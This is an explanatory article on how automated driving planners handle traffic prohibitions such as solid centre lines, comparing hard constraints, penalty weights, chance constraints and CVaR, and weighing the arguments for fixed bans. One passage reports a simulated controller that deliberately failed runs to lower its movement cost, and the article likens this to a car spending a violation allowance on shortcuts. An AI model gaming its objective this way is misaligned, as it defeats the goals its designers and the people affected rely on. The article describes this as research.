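# Fixed Prohibitions and Risk Trade-offs in Self-Driving Car Decisions

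## How does a self-driving car choose what to do, and where can a rule enter?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driving. Some of the traffic rules it has to follow prohibit an action outright, such as running a red light, passing a school bus with its stop arm out, or crossing a solid line. A forbidden action here is one that a rule prohibits in the car's actual situation, which may differ from the situation the software has inferred. Engineers can build in a prohibition in two basic ways. They can exclude the forbidden action, so that the system never selects it, or penalize it, so that the system selects it only when the alternatives score worse. Which method a car uses depends on where the rule sits in its software.

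For example, a self-driving car on a two-lane road may come up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane. The van leaves too little room to pass within the lane, and the centre line is solid. The car can wait behind the van, or it can cross the line, use the oncoming lane for a few seconds and come back.

### From sensors to steering

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and wheel sensors first collect readings. A localisation step combines these readings with a stored map to work out exactly where the car is. Perception turns the readings into a description of the scene, such as a van standing still thirty metres ahead and another car coming the other way. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over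 the next several seconds. Planning picks the car's path and speed, and control turns that plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

So the choice between waiting and crossing falls to the planner, the part of the system that chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes an open-source driving platform that splits this job in two. Behaviour planning deals with traffic rules and manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or going around an obstacle. It passes on a rough path, with points about a metre apart, and a drivable area, the region the car may use. Motion planning then computes a trajectory within that area, giving the car's path and its speed at each point. The trajectory usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, or about a hundred points. A separate validation step checks it before control receives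 it.

Then the cycle starts again with new readings. A car that waits behind the van has chosen to wait only for the current cycle, and in the next it decides again with slightly different numbers.

### When one network does most of the work

In an end-to-end system, engineers train a single network to do most of this. The simplest version takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once, because the error in the final driving output travels back through every layer. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. In imitation learning, the network learns to predict what human drivers did with the wheel and pedals. In reinforcement learning, it practises, often in simulation, and receives rewards for behaviour such as keeping wider safety margins, driving more smoothly and obeying the law.

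The label "end-to-end" covers a wide range of systems. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply it to any system whose training aims at a final driving action or plan, even if the system also builds a structured picture of the scene and has a safety filter. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes the same range, from networks that skip object detection and prediction entirely to those that learn to detect objects and estimate depth alongside the driving. Autoware's optional learned planner is a halfway case. It takes the map, the route, the tracked objects and the traffic light states as input, so only the planning is learned.

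In the van example, the modular car stores separate values for the type of the centre line, the van's speed and the oncoming car's predicted path, and an engineer can look them up afterwards. A plain end-to-end network may contain no such values. It has presumably learned something about solid lines, since most of the human drivers it copied stayed on their own side of them. But it outputs only a steering command or a trajectory, or sometimes a set of trajectories with a probability for each.

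### Confidence, cost and constraint

A self-driving car's perception system usually assigns probabilities to what it detects. A network that classifies lane markings might give a line a 0.97 probability of being solid and a 0.03 probability of being broken. The 0.97 is the network's confidence in its reading, which may still be wrong. If the network is right about only 80 of every 100 lines it rates at 0.97, it is overconfident, and engineers would call it badly calibrated.

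A network trained to imitate human drivers assigns probabilities to possible trajectories. If it gives crossing a lane line a probability of 3 percent, that roughly reflects how often human drivers crossed in similar scenes, not how confident the network is that the line is broken.

To compare trajectories, planners commonly use a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number, where lower is better. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a small one:

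J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the gap between the car's path and the desired path at time step i, and δ is the steering angle. The first sum penalises straying from the path and the second penalises jerky steering. Engineers choose the weights C₁ and C₂. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from the path.

Working planners have more terms than this. Gu, Dolan and Lee, in *Runtime-Bounded Tunable Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, mention an earlier planner with thirteen and point out that a long weighted sum is hard to tune because nobody has much intuition for what each weight does. Their own planner generates about 300 candidate trajectories and picks the best. A weighted sum doesn't distinguish terms that represent laws from terms that represent comfort. Unless somebody adds a term for crossing a solid line, the formula above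 penalizes the car for leaving its path and turning the wheel, but not for crossing the line. When outcomes are uncertain, the planner can calculate an expected cost by multiplying each outcome's cost by its probability and adding the results.

A hard constraint is a condition that every allowed trajectory must meet, regardless of the car's other goals. Gerdes and Thornton give the example of a double yellow line, which engineers can encode as a boundary on the car's motion, using the same mathematics that expresses the limits of the brakes. A planner with that constraint excludes any trajectory that crosses the line instead of weighing it against the others.

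A soft constraint is a condition that a trajectory may break at a finite penalty. In the version Gerdes and Thornton describe, the constraint normally holds, and the solver replaces it with a very high penalty only when no trajectory can meet all the constraints. Other planners always use a penalty instead of a strict constraint.

Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects*, which governs how much room the car leaves when it passes something, uses both soft and hard margins. With the example settings, the planner aims for one metre between itself and a parked car. Of that metre, 0.3 is soft, so the planner reduces or drops it when space is short. The other 0.7 is hard, and if the car can't keep that distance, the module doesn't plan a path around the parked car. A different module is responsible for stopping the car.

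### Three things to be unsure of

Back at the van, the car may be unsure of three separate things, and it is easy to run them together.

One uncertainty is whether the line is solid. Wear, glare or snow can hide a marking, and some markings differ only slightly. In the United States, a solid line paired with a broken one allows passing only from the broken-line side, according to the summary of road markings in *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of region-specific driving knowledge. A system that detects both lines but mixes up the sides gets the rule backwards. If the line type comes from a map, the uncertainty is whether the map is current and whether the car has placed itself correctly on it.

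Another is whether an exception applies. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a framework that stores "do not cross a solid line" as a base rule and adds a layer of exceptions, one of which permits crossing, with caution, to get past a stalled vehicle. In Germany, such exceptions can come from the courts. The written rule for the solid line (sign 295) forbids drivers to cross or straddle it and requires them to keep to the right of it where it separates oncoming traffic, but the courts have added a good deal. A study in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022) extracted 21 rules from 173 court decisions on the sign. One lets a driver cross to pass a vehicle that is parked or has stopped for more than a short time,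 provided that this doesn't endanger other traffic. A court in Hamm held in 1960 that an obstacle lasting only a moment doesn't qualify.

So whether crossing is lawful can depend on whether the van's driver has gone to lunch or is about to pull away. No sensor measures that, so the software has to use proxies. Autoware's module considers how long the vehicle has been standing, how near it is to a traffic light or crosswalk, and how far it has pulled over towards the side of the road. It treats a vehicle that has stopped in the lane without pulling over as ambiguous, and a setting determines whether the car may go around it. A better camera wouldn't remove all the doubt, because someone also has to have read the court decisions correctly and written the exception into the software.

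The last is whether crossing would hurt anyone. There may be a car beyond the bend, or a pedestrian about to step out from in front of the van. This depends mostly on prediction, though perception has to detect the people first. Autoware recommends a larger hard margin for parked vehicles because doors can open suddenly and people climb out. Its module can also check the traffic near the planned path and abandon the manoeuvre if the path looks unsafe.

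Whether a car may legally cross a lane line and whether crossing is safe are partly separate questions. Half a kilometre of empty road makes crossing a solid line fairly harmless but doesn't by itself make it legal, and crossing a broken line can still put the car in the path of a lorry. In Germany, at least, the two questions are linked, because the exception to the ban on crossing applies only where there is no danger to others. If the car can't establish that the oncoming lane is clear, it can't establish that crossing is legal either.

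### Five places to write "do not cross"

The earliest place a rule can enter is the map. A map can store each line's type as well as its position, and Autoware's lane-change function requires a stored line type that permits the change. The car's behaviour then depends more on how good and how recent the map is than on what the camera detects, though how much more varies by system. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the robotaxi company's map as another input alongside the sensors, so a stored line type there is presumably evidence that other inputs can override.

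For a driving system that learns from training, developers can also introduce a rule through the training data or the reward. They can remove illegal crossings from the human driving that the network copies, or penalise crossings during practice. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using rewards and penalties in a simulator. With either method, the rule is not written in the code, and how reliably the network follows it depends on the training.

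Third, a rule can enter through the planner's costs. In *Connecting the Dots* (2023), a short list of rules rates each lane line as acceptable or unacceptable to cross, and higher-priority rules override lower ones. A solid line is unacceptable. A dashed line on the car's left is acceptable only when an object is less than 20 metres ahead and no oncoming vehicle is within 50 metres. The rating sets the strength of a penalty field around the line. Because the planner compares this penalty with delay, comfort and everything else on a single scale, the car can still cross an unacceptable line when other costs outweigh the penalty.

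Engineers can instead write the rule into the planner's constraints, either by removing a manoeuvre from the list or by closing off part of the road. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that disables overtaking when it detects a no-passing zone. Autoware's *Tuning planning* describes a setting, `use_lane_type`, that determines whether the car may use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. One value lets the path shift into that lane, while another makes the car stop behind anything it can't pass within the lanes going its own way. The second value is stricter than the traffic rule, since it closes the oncoming lane even where the line is broken. While such a constraint applies, the car will not cross into the oncoming lane, however long it has waited.

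Finally, a check on the finished trajectory can enforce the rule. Autoware has a selector that removes any candidate trajectory that fails checks on vehicle limits, map boundaries marked as uncrossable, traffic lights or crosswalks, and then ranks the rest. The selector isn't used by default yet. Version 2.0.0 sends the first candidate to a planning validator instead. Waymo also runs a separate layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. A check like this is an override, a mechanism separate from the planner that can reject or replace the planner's choice. It applies the rule however the trajectory was produced, even by a neural network that nobody can interpret. It also needs a fallback, which is what the car does after a rejection.

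A car can have the rule in several of these places at once, and the versions may differ. For example, the planner might only penalise crossing the centre line, while the map marks the line as uncrossable and the final check enforces that. After a long enough delay, the planner may choose to go around the van, but the check will reject that trajectory. A bystander would see the car waiting and couldn't tell that its planner had chosen to pass.

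## What happens when a forbidden action is given a price?

The stopped van, with a few invented numbers, shows how soon a planner that only penalises crossing the centre line will cross it.

### The break-even point

Let W be the cost of waiting behind the van, K the cost of crossing a solid line, and p the probability that the car gives to the line being solid. Assume for now that crossing a broken line costs nothing and that nobody can get hurt. Waiting costs W for certain. Crossing costs K with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is pK. The planner chooses the cheaper option, which means that it crosses when

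pK < W, or equivalently p < W/K.

Suppose a car assigns a penalty of 1 to a ten-second wait and 50 to crossing a solid line. To minimize its expected penalty, it will cross when the estimated chance that the line is solid is below 2 percent, so it waits at 3 percent and crosses at 1 percent. If its probabilities are well calibrated, about one in 100 of the lines it crosses at 1 percent will be solid.

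Raising K lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero, and a longer wait pushes it back up:

| Price K | Threshold for p, 10-second wait | Threshold for p, 100-second wait | Wait after which the car crosses a line it is sure is solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 500 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10,000 seconds |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | Never |

A very low threshold also requires the perception system to estimate small probabilities accurately. With K at 1,000, the car has to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance that a line is solid from a one-in-a-hundred chance, and engineers would need many thousands of labelled examples to check that it can. Suppose the car gives some worn lines a 0.0005 chance of being solid, when one in 100 of them is. It will cross them at a true expected cost of 10, ten times the cost of waiting.

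The last column shows what happens when there is no doubt about the line. At K = 50, a wait of just over eight minutes carries a larger penalty than the violation, and some deliveries take longer than that. Whether the car crosses depends on how the planner counts time. A planner that looks ten seconds ahead and ignores earlier cycles compares a delay penalty of 1 with a violation penalty of 50 every time, so it never moves. A planner that adds up the time already lost, or forecasts how much longer the van will stay, eventually crosses. Whoever writes the delay term therefore has as much influence over whether the car crosses the solid line as whoever sets K.

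An infinite K stops this, but it can also stop the car from crossing lines it is allowed to cross. Any p above zero makes the expected cost of crossing infinite, and a classifier that outputs probabilities will rarely output exactly zero. It might give a clearly dashed line a 0.0001 chance of being solid, and the car would not cross it. A hard constraint usually avoids this problem because it applies to a line that the map or the perception system has already labelled as solid, and the labelling discards small doubts. Gerdes and Thornton compare the trouble with very large costs to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is rational because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great.

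Now add the risk of a crash. If a crash costs C and crossing raises its probability by q compared with waiting, the car crosses when

pK + qC < W.

With C at 100,000 and q at one in a million, the crash term is 0.1 and the threshold for p drops from 0.02 to 0.018. If a bend hides the oncoming lane and q rises to one in 100,000, the crash term alone equals the cost of waiting, and the car stays in its lane even if the line is certainly broken. q is negative when staying in the lane is riskier than crossing. If a lorry is coming up fast from behind and staying adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, the crash term is −100, and the car crosses even a line that is certainly solid, as most people would want it to.

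### When a finite penalty works like a ban

For many problems, a high enough finite penalty makes the car break the rule only when no lawful option exists. Such a penalty is called exact, meaning that the problem with the penalty has the same solution as the problem with the hard constraint, as long as that constraint can be met. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces the idea to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967.

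Planners usually turn a prohibition into a penalty by adding a slack variable, s, which measures how far a trajectory breaks the rule. If the rule forbids crossing a line, the planner lets the car go up to s metres over it and adds ρ·s to the objective it minimizes, where ρ is the weight on the violation. Since s can be as large as necessary, some trajectory always satisfies the relaxed rule.

How large ρ has to be depends on how quickly the rest of the cost falls as the car starts to break the rule. Suppose the van leaves just enough room for the car to squeeze past inside its lane, but the cost function favours a wider gap. Let the cost of the tight gap be 10(0.5 − x)², where x is the car's distance over the line in metres. This cost is lowest when the car is half a metre over. At the line itself, it falls at a rate of 10 per metre as the car moves further over, and this rate is the constraint's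 Lagrange multiplier. If ρ is 10 or more, crossing the line doesn't reduce the total cost, so the car stays in its lane. If ρ is 5, the trajectory with the lowest total cost runs 25 centimetres over the line.

Then people start climbing out of the van, and the software makes the gap four times as important, raising the multiplier to 40. A weight of 10, which worked as a ban before, now lets the car drive 37.5 centimetres over the line, even though the weight is the same and the car could still stay in its lane.

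For the penalty to be exact everywhere, ρ has to exceed the largest multiplier across all situations where the constraints can be met. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (Paulson, Buehler and colleagues, 2015) gives this condition and explains that the number is hard to calculate. *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming* (Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini, 2023) recounts that Kerrigan and Maciejowski proposed a procedure for finding a lower bound on the weight in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000), but judged it computationally intensive because it has to list every combination of constraints that could be active together. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) describes the bound as generally unknown in advance and treats the weight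 as a tuning parameter.

These papers mostly deal with linear systems, which are much simpler than traffic. Paulson and colleagues test their controller on a simulated fermentation plant with 12 state variables. Nobody can list every road scene, and an unusual one can raise the multiplier above whatever weight the engineers chose.

Engineers could cap the other costs instead. If they cap the cost of waiting at 40 and leave K at 50, the car won't cross a line it is sure is solid, however long it waits. But at the cap the threshold W/K is 0.8, so after 400 seconds the car will cross a line that is probably solid. Capping the cost at 1 keeps the threshold at 0.02, but then the car might wait behind a broken-down van for hours.

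### Why not use an enormous weight?

Choosing a weight of a billion or so to cover an unknown multiplier can make the problem hard to solve. Gerdes and Thornton warn that when some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others, the problem can become poorly conditioned and produce rapidly changing steering or extreme actions. A solver typically looks for the lowest cost by following slopes. If one term is 100 million times steeper than another, a step small enough for the steep term makes almost no progress on the shallow one, and rounding errors in the large term can obscure the small one entirely. Beyond some weight, the solver can no longer detect changes in the original costs. Paulson and colleagues mention the practical rule of raising the weight as far as possible without causing numerical trouble.

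*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner that penalizes most rule violations instead of forbidding them. The planner, a research prototype at TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. The penalty weights range from 10⁸ for safety to 1 for efficiency. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. Keeping a safe distance from other vehicles and staying on the road are soft constraints, so a big enough gain in comfort or efficiency can in principle outweigh a safety violation. Solving for one tier at a time would preserve the order of priority, but it takes several solver runs per cycle.

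The planner has to produce a new trajectory every 100 milliseconds. In 28,131 runs, the solver typically took 28 milliseconds, but the slowest run took 5.74 seconds. The slow runs were concentrated in the hardest scenes, where the conditioning was worst. With a 90-millisecond limit, the maximum fell to 104 milliseconds, and about 12 percent of runs hit the limit and returned the best trajectory found so far.

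Hajieghrary and colleagues also gave up exactness to make the solver more reliable. They penalise the square of each violation, so very small violations add almost no penalty. When the car squeezes past the van, with the original gap cost, a squared penalty with a weight of 1,000 still leaves it about 5 millimetres over the line. Raising the weight shrinks that distance but doesn't eliminate it. Five millimetres hardly matters on a road, but the same arithmetic applies to a red light or a pedestrian's safety margin.

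Some methods avoid the need for an enormous penalty. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* (2004) shows with an example that a large penalty can make a controlled system behave worse, and proposes checking whether the constraints can be met before solving the problem, then using that information in the solution. Falsone and colleagues work out in advance the solution that would result if the penalty grew to infinity, without giving the solver a huge weight. This solution minimises the violation first and the ordinary cost second, so it effectively ranks the rule above the cost instead of pricing it. Their method covers linear systems with quadratic costs, and driving is usually more complex and less predictable than that.

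### Limiting the probability instead

A chance constraint limits the probability of breaking a condition. The planner discards every trajectory above the limit and picks the one with the lowest total penalty from the rest. With a limit of 2 percent on crossing a solid line, the car behind the van can cross only if p is at most 0.02. This threshold is the same as with W = 1 and K = 50, but it no longer depends on W. If the line is certain to be solid, the car cannot cross it, however late the car is.

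Most of the research applies chance constraints to collisions. Tas (2023), in *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Partially Observable Environments*, explains how a planner can turn such a constraint into an ordinary safety margin if the errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose the car's estimate of its distance from the van has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The planner then needs a margin of about 47 centimetres to keep the probability of contact below 1 percent. Reducing that risk a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, takes a margin of about 74 centimetres, which is less than 30 centimetres more.

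That favourable trade-off depends on assuming that errors are normally distributed, which makes large errors extremely rare. Paulson and colleagues use an inequality that holds for any distribution with the same variance. It requires a margin of 2 metres for the 1 percent limit and 20 metres, wider than most roads, for the one-in-10,000 limit. Real perception errors probably lie somewhere in between. A tracker that is usually accurate to 20 centimetres can still miss an open door completely, and the standard deviation is a poor guide to how often that happens.

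The period a limit covers also matters. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the probability of hitting any obstacle at each time step. *U-OBCA* (2026) sets a separate limit for each obstacle at each step. A ten-second trajectory with 100 points and a limit of 1 percent per point could carry a total risk of just 1 percent if the same error would cause a violation at every point. If errors at different points were independent, the total could be 63 percent.

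The alternative is to limit the risk of the whole trajectory and divide that limit among the steps. In *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022), the user chooses the total risk budget for the planning horizon. The division works because the probability that at least one step goes wrong is no greater than the sum of the steps' separate probabilities (Boole's inequality). If 100 steps are each allowed a 0.01 percent risk, the total can't exceed 1 percent.

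Equal shares are simple but wasteful, as *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) points out. As the car passes the van, perhaps only 20 of the 100 steps involve real danger. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) credits Ono and Williams with the idea of risk allocation, in which the planner adjusts the shares as well as the trajectory. Their algorithm repeatedly moves risk from safer steps to more dangerous ones. If the 20 dangerous steps share the whole 1 percent equally, each gets 0.05 percent, and the margin beside the van shrinks from 74 to 66 centimetres.

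Even a good division leaves some of the risk budget unused. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) estimates that the unused part is small when the budget is small. With a limit of 1 percent, the true probability of failure is about 0.99 percent. In driving, much more of the budget can go unused, because errors a tenth of a second apart tend to occur together. Suppose a 1 percent budget is divided equally among 100 steps, so that each has a limit of 0.01 percent. If one misread object would cause a violation at all 100 steps, the true risk is 0.01 percent, a hundredth of what the user allowed.

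### How small allowances add up

Limiting the risk of each trajectory does not cap the total risk of a trip. The car replans many times a minute, and unless the software tracks the risk already taken, each new plan is allowed the full risk limit again. An hour contains 360 ten-second periods. If each carried the full 1 percent risk of a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in that hour would be 97 percent.

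Much smaller allowances add up in the same way. Suppose the limit on crossing a solid line is one in 10,000 per decision, and the car uses all of it in 10,000 independent decisions. The probability of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

Keeping that probability below 1 percent would require an allowance of about one in a million per decision. A planner that runs ten times a second makes 10,000 decisions in under 17 minutes, but those decisions are far from independent, since a camera that misreads a line in one frame will probably misread it in the next. Separate encounters with stopped vans are closer to independent, so they fit the calculation better. One car may never have 10,000 such encounters, but a fleet that has 500 a day will reach that number in twenty days.

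Cars in a fleet aren't quite independent either, since they run the same software. An average of one error in 10,000 could mean rare errors all over a city, or one oddly painted junction where every car misreads the line. The second is easier to find and fix, but until someone fixes it, the average badly understates the chance of an error at that junction.

To enforce a limit on risk over a whole trip, the software would have to keep track of the risk already taken. If the car had taken much of the allowed risk early on, it would then drive more cautiously and might refuse a manoeuvre it would have made earlier. No limit on risk can prevent violations indefinitely if disturbances have no upper bound. Paulson and colleagues note that, over an infinite period, such disturbances will make a system break any fixed limit on its state infinitely often.

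### Spending the allowance on purpose

The violations so far have come from bad luck or bad readings, but a planner can also use its allowance deliberately. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to reach a target without entering an unsafe area. It had to succeed at least 60 percent of the time and use as little movement as possible. The standard method minimises the average movement penalty across all runs, including failed ones. Under that method, the robot met the 60 percent requirement but deliberately failed many of the other runs by staying near the start, because failing took little movement. In the simplest of four layouts, the average penalty was 0.96 for a failed run and 16.38 for a successful one.

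A car with an allowance for crossing solid lines has the same incentive to use it if crossing saves time. To save the most time, the car uses the allowance where the queue is longest, so an apparent tolerance for error becomes a limited number of shortcuts. Schmid and colleagues consider such an allowance acceptable when a violation is easy to reverse, such as a building getting a little too warm, but meaningless when the violation is a plane crash. Crossing a centre line is easy to reverse only while nobody is coming the other way.

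Their remedy is to minimise the cost of successful runs only, so that the robot can't lower its cost by failing. The robot then failed mainly when a risky shortcut went wrong. The average cost of successful runs fell in all four layouts, from 9.21 to 7.04 in one of them, though the average over all runs rose. The equivalent for the car would be to ignore any time it saves by breaking the rule.

### How bad is the worst case?

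A chance constraint also counts every violation equally, whether the car clips the line with one tyre or drives head-on into traffic. For example, two plans might each have 1,000 equally likely outcomes, of which 990 are harmless. In the first plan, the other ten each have a harm score of 10. In the second, nine have a score of 10 and one has a score of 1,000. Both plans break the rule 1 percent of the time, so both meet a 1 percent limit.

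The two plans differ in their conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst outcomes, here the worst 1 percent. CVaR is 10 for the first plan and 109 for the second. Tas describes it as a measure of "how bad is bad" and notes that it is easier to optimise than a limit on the cutoff alone because it is convex. For suitable problems, this means that any local minimum a solver finds is also the best one. In finance, CVaR is called expected shortfall.

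A limit on CVaR doesn't forbid any particular outcome, though. A planner can still accept a terrible one if it is rare enough or if the rest of the tail is mild. CVaR also depends on the rarest events, for which engineers have the least data. If the prediction model omits the second plan's one-in-1,000 outcome, the two plans look almost the same.

### Why engineers still use prices

A plain ban also has a drawback, because a car has to do something in every cycle and a planner with only hard constraints can run out of options. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car that comes up behind an obstacle on a two-lane road with a shoulder. When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped and could not continue, so it and the obstacle blocked the road for everybody behind. When the boundaries were soft constraints and the penalty for crossing the centre line was low, as in a passing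 zone, the car went around on the left. A separate hard constraint against collisions ensured that it did so only when no traffic was coming. Where the oncoming lane was too dangerous, the car could use the shoulder.

Limits on collision risk can also leave a car stuck. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) observes that an overly conservative planner may find no feasible trajectory and halt, while human drivers often tolerate a small risk. It proposes a risk measure that engineers can use both as a constraint and in the cost function. Including it in the cost function makes the planner favor safer trajectories even among those that meet the limit.

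Giving each violation a numerical weight also makes the trade-offs explicit, and Gerdes and Thornton hope that programmers, regulators and road users will discuss the relative weights openly. They could also inspect the TORC planner's results, because the software records how far it relaxes each rule in every cycle. In 150 simulated scenes from Waymo's recorded driving data, the planner relaxed its limit on distance from other vehicles in 2.5 percent of steps and its road-edge limit in 4.9 percent. Relaxing the distance limit means the car comes closer than the chosen safe distance, but doesn't necessarily hit anything.

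Overall, the planner complied with 16 safety and traffic rules about as well as the recorded human drivers, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. But its compliance was 2.3 points lower for the speed limit and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface, mostly in difficult scenes. The record of trade-offs also leaves out 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including those on stop signs and intruding into another lane, because the planner had no separate term for them.

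The other advantage of prices is that they let a planner use uncertain information without first classifying it as true or false. Tas considers a car whose sensors report a vehicle ahead that may not exist. Braking for it may be unnecessary, but ignoring it could cause a crash. Tas's planner weights the two manoeuvres, driving on and braking, by the probability that the vehicle is there, and computes a motion in between. If the vehicle seems unlikely to exist, the car slows a little while it collects more readings. Throughout, a separate chance constraint on the braking distance keeps a full emergency stop available in case the vehicle is real.

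## Should some actions be forbidden whatever the car's confidence?

A planner with well-chosen penalties crosses the solid line only when the estimated benefit outweighs the penalty. Supporters of fixed prohibitions think that for some actions the car shouldn't make that judgement at all. They give several largely independent reasons, some much stronger than others.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) contains the broadest framework for this view. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher, and Widen, a law professor, would instead define safety as meeting a set of constraints. One constraint would be low overall risk, and others could come from the law, ethics or the people the cars affect. One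 of their examples is a rule that a robotaxi must pull out of the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates.

Their definition of a safety constraint doesn't always require a hard constraint in the planner. A safety constraint can be a limit on how much risk the cars impose on pedestrians, which a planner could meet by weighing penalties. But the fire truck rule is fixed, so the car can't stay in the lane just because the truck will probably fit past.

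### Reasons to take the choice away

A car's confidence is least reliable in scenes that its training data hardly cover. Koopman and Widen write that if the data include too few people in yellow clothing, the network may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. They also warn that road hazards may be heavy-tailed, meaning that there are very many kinds, each very rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and each turns up once in 100 million miles. A fleet will then meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average. But after 271 million miles, about what Waymo has driven without a human driver, it will have met each kind only two or three times on average, which is too few to check a stated probability of 2 percent.

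Confidence can also mislead on ordinary roads. Suppose a camera mistakes one solid line in 1,000 for a broken one. In a city where half the lines are solid, about 0.1 percent of the lines it reads as broken are really solid. Oncoming lorries are harder to see on a mountain road, and if 99 lines in 100 there are solid, the same error rate means that about 9 percent of the lines the camera reads as broken are really solid.

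If a ban on crossing solid lines applies only to lines that the car has read as solid, a car that misreads a line will still cross it. The ban does remove the car's dependence on its other estimates, such as how likely a crash is or how long a stopped van will stay. The argument for a ban is therefore strongest where the trigger, the fact that brings the rule into force, is easy to recognise and the consequences are hard to predict. For example, a car can readily detect a fire truck's siren without knowing where the truck will go at the next junction.

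Other road users also rely on the rules. A driver can take a blind bend at 80 kilometres an hour because oncoming traffic keeps to its own side. Suppose a robotaxi beyond the bend crosses into that driver's lane because it estimates the chance of meeting anyone at one in 10,000. Even if the estimate is right, the driver bears the risk without knowing to slow down.

On the other hand, human drivers break rules every day. People who share the road with them rely on dangerous violations being rare, and a planner that penalises violations heavily enough might keep them rare too. People also expect some flexibility. Koopman and Widen mention that drivers sometimes have to depart from normal road use to make room for an emergency vehicle, and an ambulance crew counts on them to do it. The reliance argument is therefore a strong reason to keep a rule where the other person can't see a violation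 coming, as at a blind bend or a red light, but a weak one on half a kilometre of empty road.

The size of the fleet also matters, because small risks allowed to each car add up and cars that run the same software share their errors. A software update that lets cars cross a lane line despite a 3 percent chance that it is solid changes the whole fleet overnight, whereas a single driver who accepts the same risk is a hazard on only a few streets.

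But a badly written ban spreads just as fast. Koopman and Widen recount mass strandings of robotaxis, including one that people blamed on a concert overloading the phone network, although the concert wasn't on the street where the cars stopped. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody had definitively tied any of them to an injury, but a car that stops to be safe can still delay an ambulance. A ban's real advantage here is that its failures are easier to notice. When a car gets stuck behind a van, people complain, and an engineer can look into it the same day. A threshold that is slightly too loose goes unnoticed until the car pulls out to pass the van and meets someone coming round the bend.

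A ban is also easier to audit than a permitted rate of violations. If the log shows the car crossing a line it had labelled solid, even once, the rule failed. To be 95 percent confident that the violation rate is below one in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a violation. Crash statistics take even longer to collect. Waymo pools the crashes from all its software releases because splitting them up would weaken the comparison, so its published totals can't show whether the latest release is worse than the one before. Engineers can, however, test every release for solid-line crossings before any customer rides in a car that runs it.

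But such a test shows only whether the software obeys its own labels, so a car that mislabels every line could still pass. It also can't show that the rule was worth having.

The last argument is about the law itself. A planner that gives a violation a penalty of 50 treats a traffic law like a toll, because the car may break the law whenever it gains enough by doing so. But paying the fine for running a red light doesn't make running it lawful. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls through stop signs when it judges the junction clear, and a study finding that this prevents rear-end crashes and makes the roads safer overall. They think people would still probably regard the car as an unreasonable risk, because it automates law-breaking. If it hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected, its maker could also face a claim for negligent driving.

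This argument is mostly a prediction about how the public and the courts would react. It doesn't show that they would be right to accept the extra rear-end crashes. The argument from duty also fails to justify an absolute ban. Most people think a driver has a duty to stay behind a solid line but may cross it to avoid hitting a child. The duty excludes certain reasons for crossing, such as being late, however late the driver is. A planner that counts the risk of a crash but ignores any time saved by breaking the rule fits that duty better than one that assigns an infinite penalty to breaking it.

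### The case from deaths and injuries

The opposing view is that the number of people killed or hurt is what matters, and a rule is worth only the harm it prevents. On this view, a car that occasionally breaks a rule but hardly ever hits anybody is better than a driver who stays in lane while reading a text message. The industry calls this standard "positive risk balance", meaning that automated cars do less harm overall than human drivers would have in their place. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by a German government ethics commission that proposed this standard together with other restrictions, such as a ban on choosing victims by their personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. They complain that companies and engineers usually quote only the part about risk balance.
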